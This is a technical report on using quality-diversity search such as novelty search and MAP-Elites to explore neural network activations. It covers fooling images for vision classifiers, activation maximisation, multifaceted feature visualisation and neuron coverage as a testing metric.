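# Quality-diversity search over the internal activations of neural networks

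## Quality-diversity search and the activations inside a network

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that look for many different good solutions to a problem instead of a single best one. It grew out of evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions with small random changes and keeps the better copies. Much of the early work was in robotics. For instance, researchers used these methods to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch gaits after losing a leg. Researchers have since applied the methods to image generation, engineering design and language model testing.

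A smaller body of work applies the same idea to activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Some researchers search for inputs that make different parts of a network respond. Others alter the activations directly and record how the output changes. Both groups hope that a varied collection of examples will reveal more about the network than its average behaviour or its single most extreme response. Few of these experiments use a complete quality-diversity algorithm, so the parts of one need some explanation.

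### Activations, layers and frozen models

A neural network consists of many units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is the unit's activation for that input.

A network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer computes its activations from the network's input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The layers before the last one are called hidden layers. The activations of one layer form a vector, and the space of all vectors they could form is the layer's activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit, so it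 is part of a plane for a layer with two units and has 4,096 dimensions for a layer with 4,096 units, a common width.

After training, a network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations vary with the input. A frozen model is a trained network whose weights stay fixed during a search. Because the same weights process every candidate, any difference between two activation vectors must come from the candidates or from an edit the researcher made, which makes the results easier to interpret.

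The simplest way to study activations is to run a large set of ordinary inputs through a frozen model and record each unit's activations, but this shows only the behavior those inputs produce. If a unit stays at zero for all of them, it may respond to something missing from the dataset or to nothing at all. A search can construct new inputs that may help distinguish these cases.

### Novelty search

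One way to reach unfamiliar solutions is to stop rewarding good ones. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) set out in *Abandoning Objectives*, a candidate's score depends only on how much it differs from other candidates. The experimenter begins by choosing a behaviour descriptor, meaning the measurements by which two solutions count as alike or different. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor could be the point where the robot stops. The novelty of a candidate x is then its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

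ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the solutions whose descriptors lie closest to that of x, drawn from the current population and a stored archive of earlier solutions. A large ρ means the search has rarely visited the region around x's descriptor. Candidates with high scores become the parents of new ones, and any candidate whose score passes a set threshold enters the archive permanently. Without the archive, a search could leave a region, lose all record of it and later count it as new.

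Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots whose small neural networks evolved during the search. In their harder maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, so a robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. Novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. The same evolutionary algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the goal, and in 4 of 40 when it selected parents at random.

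The method's success depends heavily on what there is to discover. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander into empty space and stop somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2. An activation space may likewise contain large regions that are easy to reach with meaningless inputs, and rewarding difference alone would not steer a search away from them.

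### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms reintroduce a measure of quality but apply it locally. Each solution has a fitness, the score used to rank solutions of the same kind, and competes only with solutions that resemble it. The best known of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates it with robot design, where the algorithm looks for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight rather than the fastest robot overall.

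The experimenter supplies a fitness function and a descriptor, and divides the range of each descriptor measurement into intervals. The intervals cut the descriptor space into cells, each of which can hold one solution. After placing a batch of random solutions in their cells, the algorithm repeats the following loop:

1. Select: pick an occupied cell at random and take its solution as the parent.
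2. Vary: make a copy of the parent with small random changes.
3. Evaluate: measure the copy's fitness and its descriptor.
4. Place: find the cell to which the descriptor belongs.
5. Replace if better: store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy has a higher fitness than the present occupant. Otherwise discard it.

Each cell keeps the best solution the search has found for it, called its elite. A mediocre elite stays in the archive until the search finds a better solution for the same cell, even if other cells have much better elites.

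Keeping mediocre solutions can help a search because they can serve as stepping stones to better ones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in one experiment and found that most had a parent from a nearby part of the map, but lines of descent often crossed long distances. Local competition also has theoretical support. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared MAP-Elites with a plain evolutionary algorithm that stores equally many solutions but makes them all compete with one another. One of their test problems was set cover, which asks for the group of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain m given elements. They proved that MAP-Elites comes within a factor of ln m + 1 of the optimum in polynomial expected time, while on some instances the plain algorithm needs exponential expected time to come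 within even a factor of 2^(m+1)/m. These proofs concern particular mathematical problems, so they do not guarantee an advantage on a neural network.

### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage, one of the two numbers usually used to summarise an archive, measures how much of the descriptor space the search has reached. Researchers compute it in slightly different ways. Qian and colleagues count the filled cells, while *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the filled cells as a fraction of all cells. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, which they estimate by counting every cell that any run of any algorithm has filled. Their preliminary results also show why coverage needs a baseline. In an experiment on evolved neural networks, MAP-Elites had the highest coverage, but random sampling came second, ahead of a conventional evolutionary algorithm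 and a version of novelty search with local competition.

The QD-score is the total fitness of the elites in all filled cells. It rises when the search fills a new cell with a solution of positive fitness or replaces an elite with a better one. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, used it on a maze with 1,024 cells and a top fitness of 1,000 per cell, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 because many of their cells held robots that never got out of a dead end. All of these runs filled every cell, so coverage alone would not have distinguished them.

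Both numbers depend on the cells the experimenter chooses. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) wanted to compare descriptors of different dimensions, so they did not use either number. They tested their archives on new tasks instead, for example by blocking paths in a maze and checking whether some stored robot could still reach the goal. Similarly, 80 per cent coverage of one set of units in a neural network is not comparable with 80 per cent coverage of another.

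### Three roles for activations

A complete quality-diversity search needs something to vary, a descriptor, a fitness function, and an archive in which similar solutions compete. The search can vary activations, and the descriptor and fitness function can each be computed from them.

Activations are the search space when the search varies an internal vector and the rest of the network computes the result. For example, a researcher might add a steering vector to a language model's activations and see how its answers change. A similar method searches over latent codes, the vectors from which a generative model produces its outputs.

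More often, the search varies ordinary inputs and uses the resulting activations as the descriptor. Two images then count as different if they produce different activations in a chosen layer, even if they look alike to a person. The search cannot move directly to an unvisited part of the activation space, because nobody knows in advance which input leads there. Mouret and Clune note more generally that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if one could take steps directly in the descriptor space, because one could then search that space exhaustively. A search that edits activations directly therefore gains little from using the same activations as its descriptor, and would do better to describe solutions by the network's output.

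Using activations as the descriptor also risks rewarding variety that doesn't help the search reach its goal. In their maze experiments, Pugh and colleagues distinguish descriptors that are aligned with fitness, such as a robot's final position, from unaligned ones, such as the directions it faced along the way. On their hardest maze, searches that rewarded variety in direction alone reached the goal less often than a search that rewarded only fitness. Even for collecting good robots with varied directions, rewarding variety in final position worked better. Hidden activations are not guaranteed to be aligned with fitness, so a search could find hundreds of distinct activation patterns without getting closer to the inputs the researcher cares about.

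Finally, activations can supply the fitness. The search might keep the image that activates a certain unit most strongly, or the one that receives the highest confidence from an output unit. Diversity then has to come from some other measurement or from having a separate cell for each unit.

A quality-diversity search can use network vectors for its search space, fitness and descriptors. In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) searched the latent space of the image generator StyleGAN2 for varied pictures of "a detective from a noir film". They computed the fitness and the seven descriptor measurements with CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into vectors so that a program can compare them. The experiment provides little information about the hidden layers of either network, because its aim was to make pictures and the CLIP vectors are that network's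 final output.

The later cases have little in common besides these roles, so this report compares them by role. Experiments that maximise one unit's activation answer a different question from experiments that look for new combinations of activations, even if both have the same count of "activated neurons".

### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how the parts fit together. Suppose that a frozen network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

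h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ + 2h₂

The search varies the inputs, with the pair of hidden activations (h₁, h₂) as the descriptor and the output as the fitness, so activations appear in two of their three roles. Splitting each hidden activation at 0.5 gives four cells: neither is above 0.5, only h₁ is, only h₂ is, or both are. Suppose the search tries five candidates in turn.

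| Candidate (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | only h₁ | fills an empty cell |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | only h₂ | fills an empty cell |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither | fills an empty cell |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | neither | replaces (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | only h₁ | replaces (0.9, 0.1) |

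The candidate (0.5, 0.5) enters the archive despite its output of zero because its cell was empty. The first better candidate in that cell replaces it. At the end, the archive holds (1, 0.1), (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the QD-score is 1.1 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.6. A search for the highest output alone would move toward (1, 1), where the output is 2, and would not specifically preserve examples in which h₁ is large.

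The fourth cell is still empty, and in this network it must remain so. When both units are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and

h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1,

which cannot exceed 1 because x₁ cannot. For both units to lie above 0.5, their sum would have to be more than 1. No input can achieve this, so coverage is three quarters if one counts all the cells and complete if one counts only those that can be filled.

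According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty either because no solution belongs there or because the search has failed to find one that does. The archive looks the same in either case. Had the search stopped after the first two candidates, the "neither" cell would have been just as empty as the "both" cell. Two lines of algebra are enough to distinguish these explanations here, but a large network rarely allows such a short proof. More searching can show that a cell is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. Empty cells in a map of real activations are therefore weak evidence about what the network can do.

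The filled cells could also be improved. The best possible output is 2 in the "only h₂" cell, 1.5 in the "neither" cell and just under 1.5 in the "only h₁" cell. The QD-score could therefore approach 5, even though coverage is already at its maximum.

A researcher can fill the impossible cell by searching the activations directly instead of the inputs. Setting both hidden units to 0.9 gives an output of 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7, more than any real input can produce. This is an extreme case of an off-distribution activation, a vector unlike those that ordinary inputs produce. The result correctly shows how the output layer would treat such a vector, but it is not evidence that the network ever behaves this way in use.

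### Why raw activations do not fit a grid

Two units with two intervals each make four cells. Each additional unit multiplies the number of cells by its number of intervals, so 4,096 units with ten intervals each would make 10^4096 cells. Even with only two intervals per unit, there would be 2^4096 cells, or about 10^1233. A computer that tested a billion inputs per second for a century would test only about 3 × 10^18. Nearly every candidate would land in its own cell, so candidates would almost never compete, and coverage would be effectively zero.

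Quality-diversity search runs into trouble well below 4,096 dimensions. Vassiliades and colleagues found that researchers had used MAP-Elites only with descriptors of two to six dimensions. Ten years later, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) still reported in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* that hand-designed descriptors usually have fewer than ten dimensions.

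Vassiliades and colleagues proposed a version of MAP-Elites that fixes the number of cells in advance. It spreads a chosen number of points, say 10,000, evenly over the descriptor space and assigns each candidate to the nearest point. This solves the memory problem, but the same number of cells now has to divide up a vastly larger space. As Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out, each cell becomes so large that a small change to a parent will seldom move its offspring into a different one. Tjanaka and colleagues measured a related effect in a benchmark with ten descriptor dimensions and 10,000 cells. A leading algorithm generated 540 candidates per round, and the number of different cells they landed in fell to about 30 as the search went on, even though the candidates still differed from one another.

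The most direct remedy is to choose a few axes, such as two or three units or a few summary measurements like the average activation of a layer, and divide only those into intervals. The resulting map is easy to read, and MAP-Elites works as intended. But two inputs count as the same whenever they fall in the same intervals on the chosen axes, no matter how much they differ in the thousands of units left out. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which parts of the network are interesting, although finding those parts is often the purpose of the study.

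Another approach uses nearest-neighbour distance instead of cells, as novelty search does. Distances take little compute even between very long vectors, and Lehman and Stanley found no significant loss of performance in their maze when they lengthened the descriptor from 2 numbers to 400. An archive can also take fitness into account, for instance by admitting a candidate if it is far enough from its neighbours or fitter than they are. The required distance then needs careful tuning. If it is too large, only very novel or very fit candidates can enter, according to *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025). Hedayatian and Nikolaidis avoid a fixed threshold with an algorithm that improves a group of solutions together and penalizes each pair of good solutions whose descriptors are close together.

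Novelty scores based on distance depend on k, the number of nearest neighbours used, and on the scale of the units. In the two-unit network, if the first three candidates form the archive and k = 1, the candidate (0.8, 0.6) has a novelty of 0.32 and (1, 0.1) has a novelty of 0.14. With k = 2, the scores are 0.38 and 0.52, which reverses the order. In a large layer, if a few units have much larger activations than the rest, they will largely determine which inputs count as new.

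The remaining option is learned compression, in which a second network or a statistical method reduces the long vector to a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) introduced such a method for robots.

High-dimensional descriptors may also become more practical if researchers can specify which points are worth reaching. Tjanaka and colleagues used whole images as descriptors and landscape photographs as targets. For each landscape, their algorithm searched for a picture of a hiker that suited it, such as a hiker in a thick jacket for the mountains. The algorithm trains a small network to estimate how good a solution must be at any point in the descriptor space to count as an improvement, so two candidates in the same cell can receive different scores. Activation vectors recorded from real inputs could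 serve as targets in the same way. That would keep the search close to activations the network actually produces, but it would also tie the search to the dataset whose gaps it was meant to fill.

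## Images evolved to excite units of a vision network

A quality-diversity search can use an image classifier to define both diversity and quality. The classifier's last layer has one output unit for each class, and the softmax function turns those outputs into confidences that add up to 1. The search can give each class its own cell in an archive and use the network's confidence in that class as the fitness of an image in that cell.

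Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran such a search in 2014. They hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but most of the archive filled with static and abstract patterns that the networks classified, often with near certainty, as digits or everyday objects. Researchers now call such pictures fooling images.

The experiments used two kinds of frozen network. LeNet is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an error rate of 0.94 per cent. AlexNet is a larger network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs.

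### One cell per class

The search kept one image in each class's cell but, unlike in standard MAP-Elites, an image could enter several cells at once. The network scored each new image for every class, and the image replaced the champion of any class in which it scored higher. Suppose the champions for starfish and jellyfish have scores of 0.20 and 0.10. A new image that scores 0.30 for starfish and 0.15 for jellyfish replaces both, even if its parent was the champion for mushroom. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) notes that each cell in such a search may have a completely different fitness function.

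The search therefore used only the output layer's activations to measure both diversity and quality. Two images with very different hidden activations competed for the same cell if both scored well for the starfish class.

### What the image encoding contributed

The team encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding stores separate values for every pixel and mutates each value independently. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 values.

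The other encoding stores each image as a function, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. For example, the formula brightness = sin(20πx), with x running from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, draws ten vertical stripes. A single mutation that changes the 20 to 40 makes twenty stripes. CPPNs combine many simple functions, so they easily produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used them to breed recognisable pictures on Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which images will have offspring.

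On MNIST, the direct encoding produced static and the CPPNs produced strokes and bars, but neither produced recognisable digits. LeNet still classified some CPPN images as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence after only a few generations, and by generation 200 the median confidence had reached that level. Across 50 independent runs, images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for the digit 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search had therefore found parts of digits that help to distinguish one from another.

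On ImageNet, which was harder, the direct encoding reached high confidence for far fewer classes, but the CPPN images had a median confidence of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence was 60.3 per cent on all real validation photographs and 86.7 per cent on those it classified correctly, so its confidence alone would not have separated the evolved patterns from photographs.

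Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's leading explanation was that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. In a high-dimensional space, the region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the part containing photographs of starfish. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region, even if the image resembles nothing in the training data. A model that also estimated the probability of the image itself could discount such images, but the generative models of the time did not scale well to images like ImageNet's.

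Gradient ascent also reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognisable images, so the effect did not require evolution. This method calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the confidence, then adjusts the whole image accordingly. The evolutionary search showed how varied such images could be, since the patterns differed greatly between classes and often between runs for the same ImageNet class.

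### Retraining and transfer to other networks

Adding fooling images to the training data did not lastingly lower the confidence of MNIST networks in newly evolved ones. The team added images that had fooled one network to the training data as an eleventh class, trained a new network and evolved images against it. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence in newly evolved images fluctuated between 72.52 and 99.99 per cent, and was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth network.

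One round of retraining the ImageNet network, with 9,000 fooling images as class 1,001, reduced its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images, which CPPNs had also generated, in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the general style of CPPN images. The drop in confidence is therefore weak evidence that retraining protects against fooling images from another encoding.

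The team also checked whether the images merely exploited quirks of one network. Two AlexNet-type ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of each other's images on average. Agreement was much lower between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would give about 0.1 per cent, so many images must contain features that both networks use. But the search also fitted its images to the particular network, since the network used in the search had the higher confidence in 96.6 per cent of the cases where the two AlexNet-type networks agreed.

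Fooling several networks at once was harder but still possible. When the fitness was the average confidence of three networks, the search found images that scored at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations.

### Innovation Engines

In 2015 the same three researchers proposed the Innovation Engine, a creative use for this combination of a classifier and an archive. It replaces the hand-made distance measure of novelty search with a deep network. A search for novelty in raw pixels can produce new static indefinitely. With a network that recognises kinds of object, a church and an obelisk would count as different, but two patches of static might not.

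The first version was much simpler than the proposal. The ultimate aim was to do without labelled data, but this version used an ImageNet classifier with fixed classes. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies MAP-Elites to sound, points out that the early systems took both the behaviour space and the fitness from such a classifier. The CPPN images still included many creative depictions of real objects, and a selection won an award in a competitive university art show.

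The same method, with the same fitness function, produced both recognisable and unrecognisable images. Confidence rises when an image contains features that distinguish its class from the other 999, whether or not those features form an object. Drawing a matchstick or a ping-pong ball takes little more than a simple shape, and the fooling experiments produced recognisable examples of both. Many other images only suggested their class, and some became recognisable only once the viewer knew the label. The CPPN encoding made both regular, object-like images and striking abstract patterns easier to find.

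Lehman, Risi and Clune made the task more demanding in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (2016) by evolving objects instead of flat images. A CPPN determined the density and colour of material at each point of a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. A graphics program rendered each object from six angles, and a network similar to GoogLeNet classified the six pictures. An object's fitness for a class was the product of the network's six confidences in that class.

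Multiplying the confidences penalises an object that looks right from only some directions. An object with five confidences of 0.95 and one of 0.01 gets a product of about 0.008, while one with six confidences of 0.5 scores higher, at about 0.016, even though most of its pictures are less convincing. This rules out some of the ways a flat image can score highly without resembling anything in particular, but an object can still do so by combining features that raise the classifier's confidence from every angle.

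Each of the two main runs tested 2.5 million objects. Their champions included a banana, a goblet and a conch, but only 18.2 per cent of the cells in the better run held objects with an average confidence above 0.85. Progress often stalled for geometrically complex classes, such as grocery stores, and for very specific ones, such as individual dog breeds.

In shorter experiments, letting the background colour evolve significantly raised the classifier's confidence, but letting the lighting evolve did not. Lehman and colleagues had expected that a classifier might rely on context, for instance by recognising a fish only against blue. High confidence in an evolved fish may therefore partly reflect the background colour rather than the fish's shape.

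#### Does searching for all classes at once help?

The images in the archive also served as stepping stones, because an image kept for one class could have a descendant that was excellent for another. *AI-GAs* (2019), a later account of the Innovation Engine work from the same research group, calls this goal switching and describes it as essential for avoiding local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve.

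*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023), which evolved images for 14 objectives at once, independently supports the mechanism. With as few as 50 elites, each kept for a different subset of the objectives, its method outperformed a simple single-objective search. The advantage depended on parents producing children that became elites in other cells. Similarly, Lehman and colleagues improved performance by adding cells for broader categories, such as dogs in general, to their 1,000 classes, presumably because an image of a generic dog is a useful step towards one of a pug.

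The size of the benefit depends on how much computation each single-class search gets. A search that tests 2.5 million candidates for 1,000 classes averages only 2,500 per class. It could do better than 1,000 separate searches of 2,500 candidates each, yet do worse on starfish than one search that tests all 2.5 million candidates for that class alone. The first comparison matters more to someone who wants examples for every class.

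#### What people recognised

To check whether the objects looked right to people, Lehman and colleagues recruited 23 participants through social media and asked them 20 questions each. For each question, participants ranked three pictures by how closely they resembled a named class. One picture showed an object that the network had assigned to the class with a confidence above 0.95, another had a confidence near 0.2, and the third showed a high-confidence object from an unrelated class.

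Participants ranked both the high-confidence and the moderate-confidence pictures significantly above the unrelated ones, and the unrelated picture was never the group's favourite. The network's confidence was therefore somewhat related to human judgement. But the test was easy, because the questions came only from classes in which evolution had succeeded, participants knew which class to look for, and a picture needed only a vague resemblance to that class to beat an unrelated object. Asking participants to name the object without a label would have been a stricter test.

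The researchers also had five objects 3D-printed and gave photographs of them to the same network. It labelled the starfish correctly. For the hammerhead shark, its top label was "hammer" and the correct label ranked eighth, which suggests that the object combined features of a hammer and a shark.

### From output classes to hidden units

An output unit has a name, so one can at least ask whether an image that excites it looks like its class. A hidden unit has no name, and researchers often search for strong stimuli precisely to find out what it responds to. This technique is activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem as

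x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply. Without R, the search often ends in noise, much as it did with the fooling images. The penalty makes the result easier to interpret, but it also means that the researcher has decided in advance what kind of image may appear.

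Another way to exclude noise is to search the latent codes of an image generator G for a code h whose image G(h) strongly activates the unit. XDream, a method from neuroscience, does this with a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that combines and mutates the better codes. It needs only the activation for each image, not the network's weights, so researchers can also use it on neurons in a monkey's visual cortex.

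Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on artificial networks, where they could compare its images with a very large set of photographs. Their main target was CaffeNet, a slightly modified AlexNet. They chose 100 units from each of four layers and gave each search 10,000 images, in 500 generations of 20. They divided the activation produced by the best final image by the highest activation that any of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs produced in the same unit. A ratio above 1 meant the image activated the unit more strongly than any of the photographs did.

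The image evolved for the goldfish output unit gave an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best photograph in all of ImageNet and 30.67 for the best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs. Evolved images also excited their target units significantly more than the best photographs did in all four tested layers of CaffeNet and in most layers of five other ImageNet networks. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks from the Inception family.

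These results are partly due to the generator, which was trained to reconstruct images from the activations of fc6, a hidden layer of CaffeNet with 4,096 units. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, it can also draw a vast range of contours, colours and textures that do not form a particular object. In *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) compared this generator with generators based on other layers and with a search over raw pixels. Generators based on most of the higher layers worked about equally well. Searching raw pixels worked poorly for most targets, but about as well as the generators for conv2, an early layer whose units respond to simpler patterns. As with CPPNs, a suitable encoding mattered most when the target was complex.

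XDream searches over latent codes and uses one unit's activation as the fitness. It has no behaviour descriptor and keeps no diverse archive. Although each run tests 10,000 images, the analysis focuses on the best image of the last generation. Evolved images beat 1.4 million photographs in activation, which shows that the search can find strong stimuli, but not how many different kinds exist.

Xiao and Kreiman started searches from ten different sets of random codes and reached similar activations with images that differed in detail. They then blended pairs of these images by interpolating between their codes. In the later layers, the halfway image activated the unit less than either endpoint did. The strong stimuli may therefore lie in separate regions of the code space or in one curved region. Keeping an archive of intermediate images, rather than only the best one, could help to distinguish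 these possibilities.

The winning image was not necessarily the best possible one. In the later layers, searches that began with the unit's 20 best photographs reached higher activations than searches that began with random codes, so the searches from random codes must have stopped short of the maximum.

### Units that respond to several kinds of image

Repeating the search from different random images often leads to similar results. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, obtained more varied images by choosing the starting points from real photographs. They called the different kinds of image that excite one unit its facets.

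For an output unit, the method starts with the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. It records each photograph's activations in fc7, a hidden layer with 4,096 units, and compresses each activation vector first to 50 numbers and then to two. A clustering algorithm divides the resulting points into ten groups. For each group, the method averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre and starts ordinary activation maximisation from this blurry image. This produces up to ten distinct images for one unit.

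For the bell pepper unit, the search produced images of red, yellow and green peppers, some alone and others in groups. For the movie theatre unit, it produced images of rows of seats and of the outside of a building at night. A search for the single best image would have missed most of these, and might have combined several in one picture.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea to hidden units, starting from the 1,000 validation images or image patches that activated each unit most. They noticed no facets in the first two layers. From the third layer onwards, the facets differed in colour and pose, and in higher layers they could show quite different objects. The team picked the published examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the trend but don't measure how common it is.

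One unit in fc6 produced an image that looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so the team described it as a "something underwater" unit. The unit may respond to an abstract property of underwater scenes, or the clustering may have failed to separate several distinct facets. Two other visualisation methods did not settle the question.

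This experiment uses hidden activations as a measure of difference more directly than the others in this section. It groups images by their activations in fc7 or in the chosen unit's own layer, and uses that unit's activation as the fitness. But the groups only determine where each search starts. Images can leave their group afterwards, and they do not compete for places. In one case, searches that started from a photocopier and a truck both ended with something like a yellow dog. Seeds that showed stuffed or cut peppers turned into whole peppers.

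The method also finds only facets for which the dataset contains examples, and the researcher chooses how many there are. A quality-diversity search could let new images start their own groups and would check each image's group after every change. The researcher would then have to decide how far apart two images should be and by what measure, a difficulty that Nguyen and colleagues raise about enforcing diversity in general.

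### From exciting a unit to explaining it

The image that most excites a unit may excite other units just as much, which is one problem with treating the image as a picture of what the unit represents. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the output unit for hartebeest, an antelope. An image that maximises this unit's activation is likely to activate the unit for impala strongly too, because the animals look alike.

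Suppose one image gives activations of 12 for hartebeest and 13 for impala, while another gives 10 and 5. A search for the highest hartebeest activation would select the first image. But if these are the only two classes, softmax gives hartebeest a confidence of 0.27 for the first image and 0.99 for the second. The second image is better evidence of what distinguishes the hartebeest unit from the impala unit.

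A highly selective image is not necessarily meaningful. The fooling experiments used softmax confidence as the fitness, and their images were highly selective for one class out of 1,000. Certain bars or textures were enough to produce a response, but the network may also use other features when it classifies photographs.

The evolved goldfish image activated its unit almost 1.8 times as strongly as the best of the 1.4 million photographs did. It may have done so by exaggerating the same features that matter in ordinary photographs, but the activation alone is not enough to establish this.

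Nguyen and colleagues argued that their recognisable images contradict an earlier conclusion, drawn from fooling images, that classifiers learn a few distinctive details rather than the overall structure of objects. Their images show that pictures with a plausible layout can excite the units strongly. But the searches began with averages of real photographs and favoured smooth images, so some of the structure came from the method. The objects in the resulting images often did not follow the outlines left in the average and were a different size, which suggests that the starting image did not supply all the structure. Both the fooling images and the recognisable ones are compatible with a unit that responds to whole objects and also to isolated details.

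Follow-up tests can separate these possibilities. If a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, researchers can remove the bird, remove the branch, or move the bird to a different background. Xiao and Kreiman caution that even a diverse set of optimal stimuli does not fully characterise a neuron, and recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses for further experiments. They add that the thousands of weaker images from each search may reveal more about a unit's responses than the strongest one. A varied archive would be useful for the same reason, especially if it included similar images to which the unit responds weakly.

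These experiments used convolutional networks from the 2010s and earlier, most often AlexNet and its close relatives, so their results do not show how easily a search can fool a current vision model. Even in 2015, only about one in five images evolved against one ImageNet architecture received the same label from another. Old fooling images would therefore be a poor test of a newer model, and a fair test would have to repeat the search against it.

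## Test inputs selected by the hidden neurons they activate

Software testers look for inputs that activate hidden neurons because they want to find a network's mistakes before its users do, and they need a way to judge whether a set of test inputs has exercised enough of the network. For ordinary programs, a common measure is code coverage, the share of lines or branches that run during the tests. If a line never runs, the tests cannot reveal a bug in it.

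Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. The input changes the numbers being multiplied, but rarely changes which multiplications take place. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random test inputs were enough to run all the code in each of 15 networks. They proposed counting the neurons that test inputs activate instead of the lines of code they run.

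### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t. For a set of test inputs T,

NCov(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x. In the two-unit network described earlier, with t = 0.5, the input (0.9, 0.1) activates h₁ and (0.9, 0.8) activates h₂. These two inputs give a neuron coverage of 100 per cent, although they fill only two of the three cells that inputs can reach. Counting neurons one at a time avoids the enormous grids that combinations of activations would need. A layer of 4,096 neurons has only 4,096 items to tick off. The price is that the measure ignores combinations altogether.

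The threshold largely determines the measured coverage. Pei and colleagues' ten inputs never activated more than 34 per cent of a network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75, and activated at most 1.5 per cent in the ImageNet networks. But Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, cite an experiment in which 25 random digits covered almost all the neurons of an MNIST classifier. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled each layer's activations to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage of sets of 100 images on eight networks. It averaged 85.6 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 per cent at 0.75.

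A finer version, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of activations each neuron had during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With ten sections per neuron, the layer of 4,096 neurons has 40,960 items. This measure gives credit for weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, but it still treats each neuron separately.

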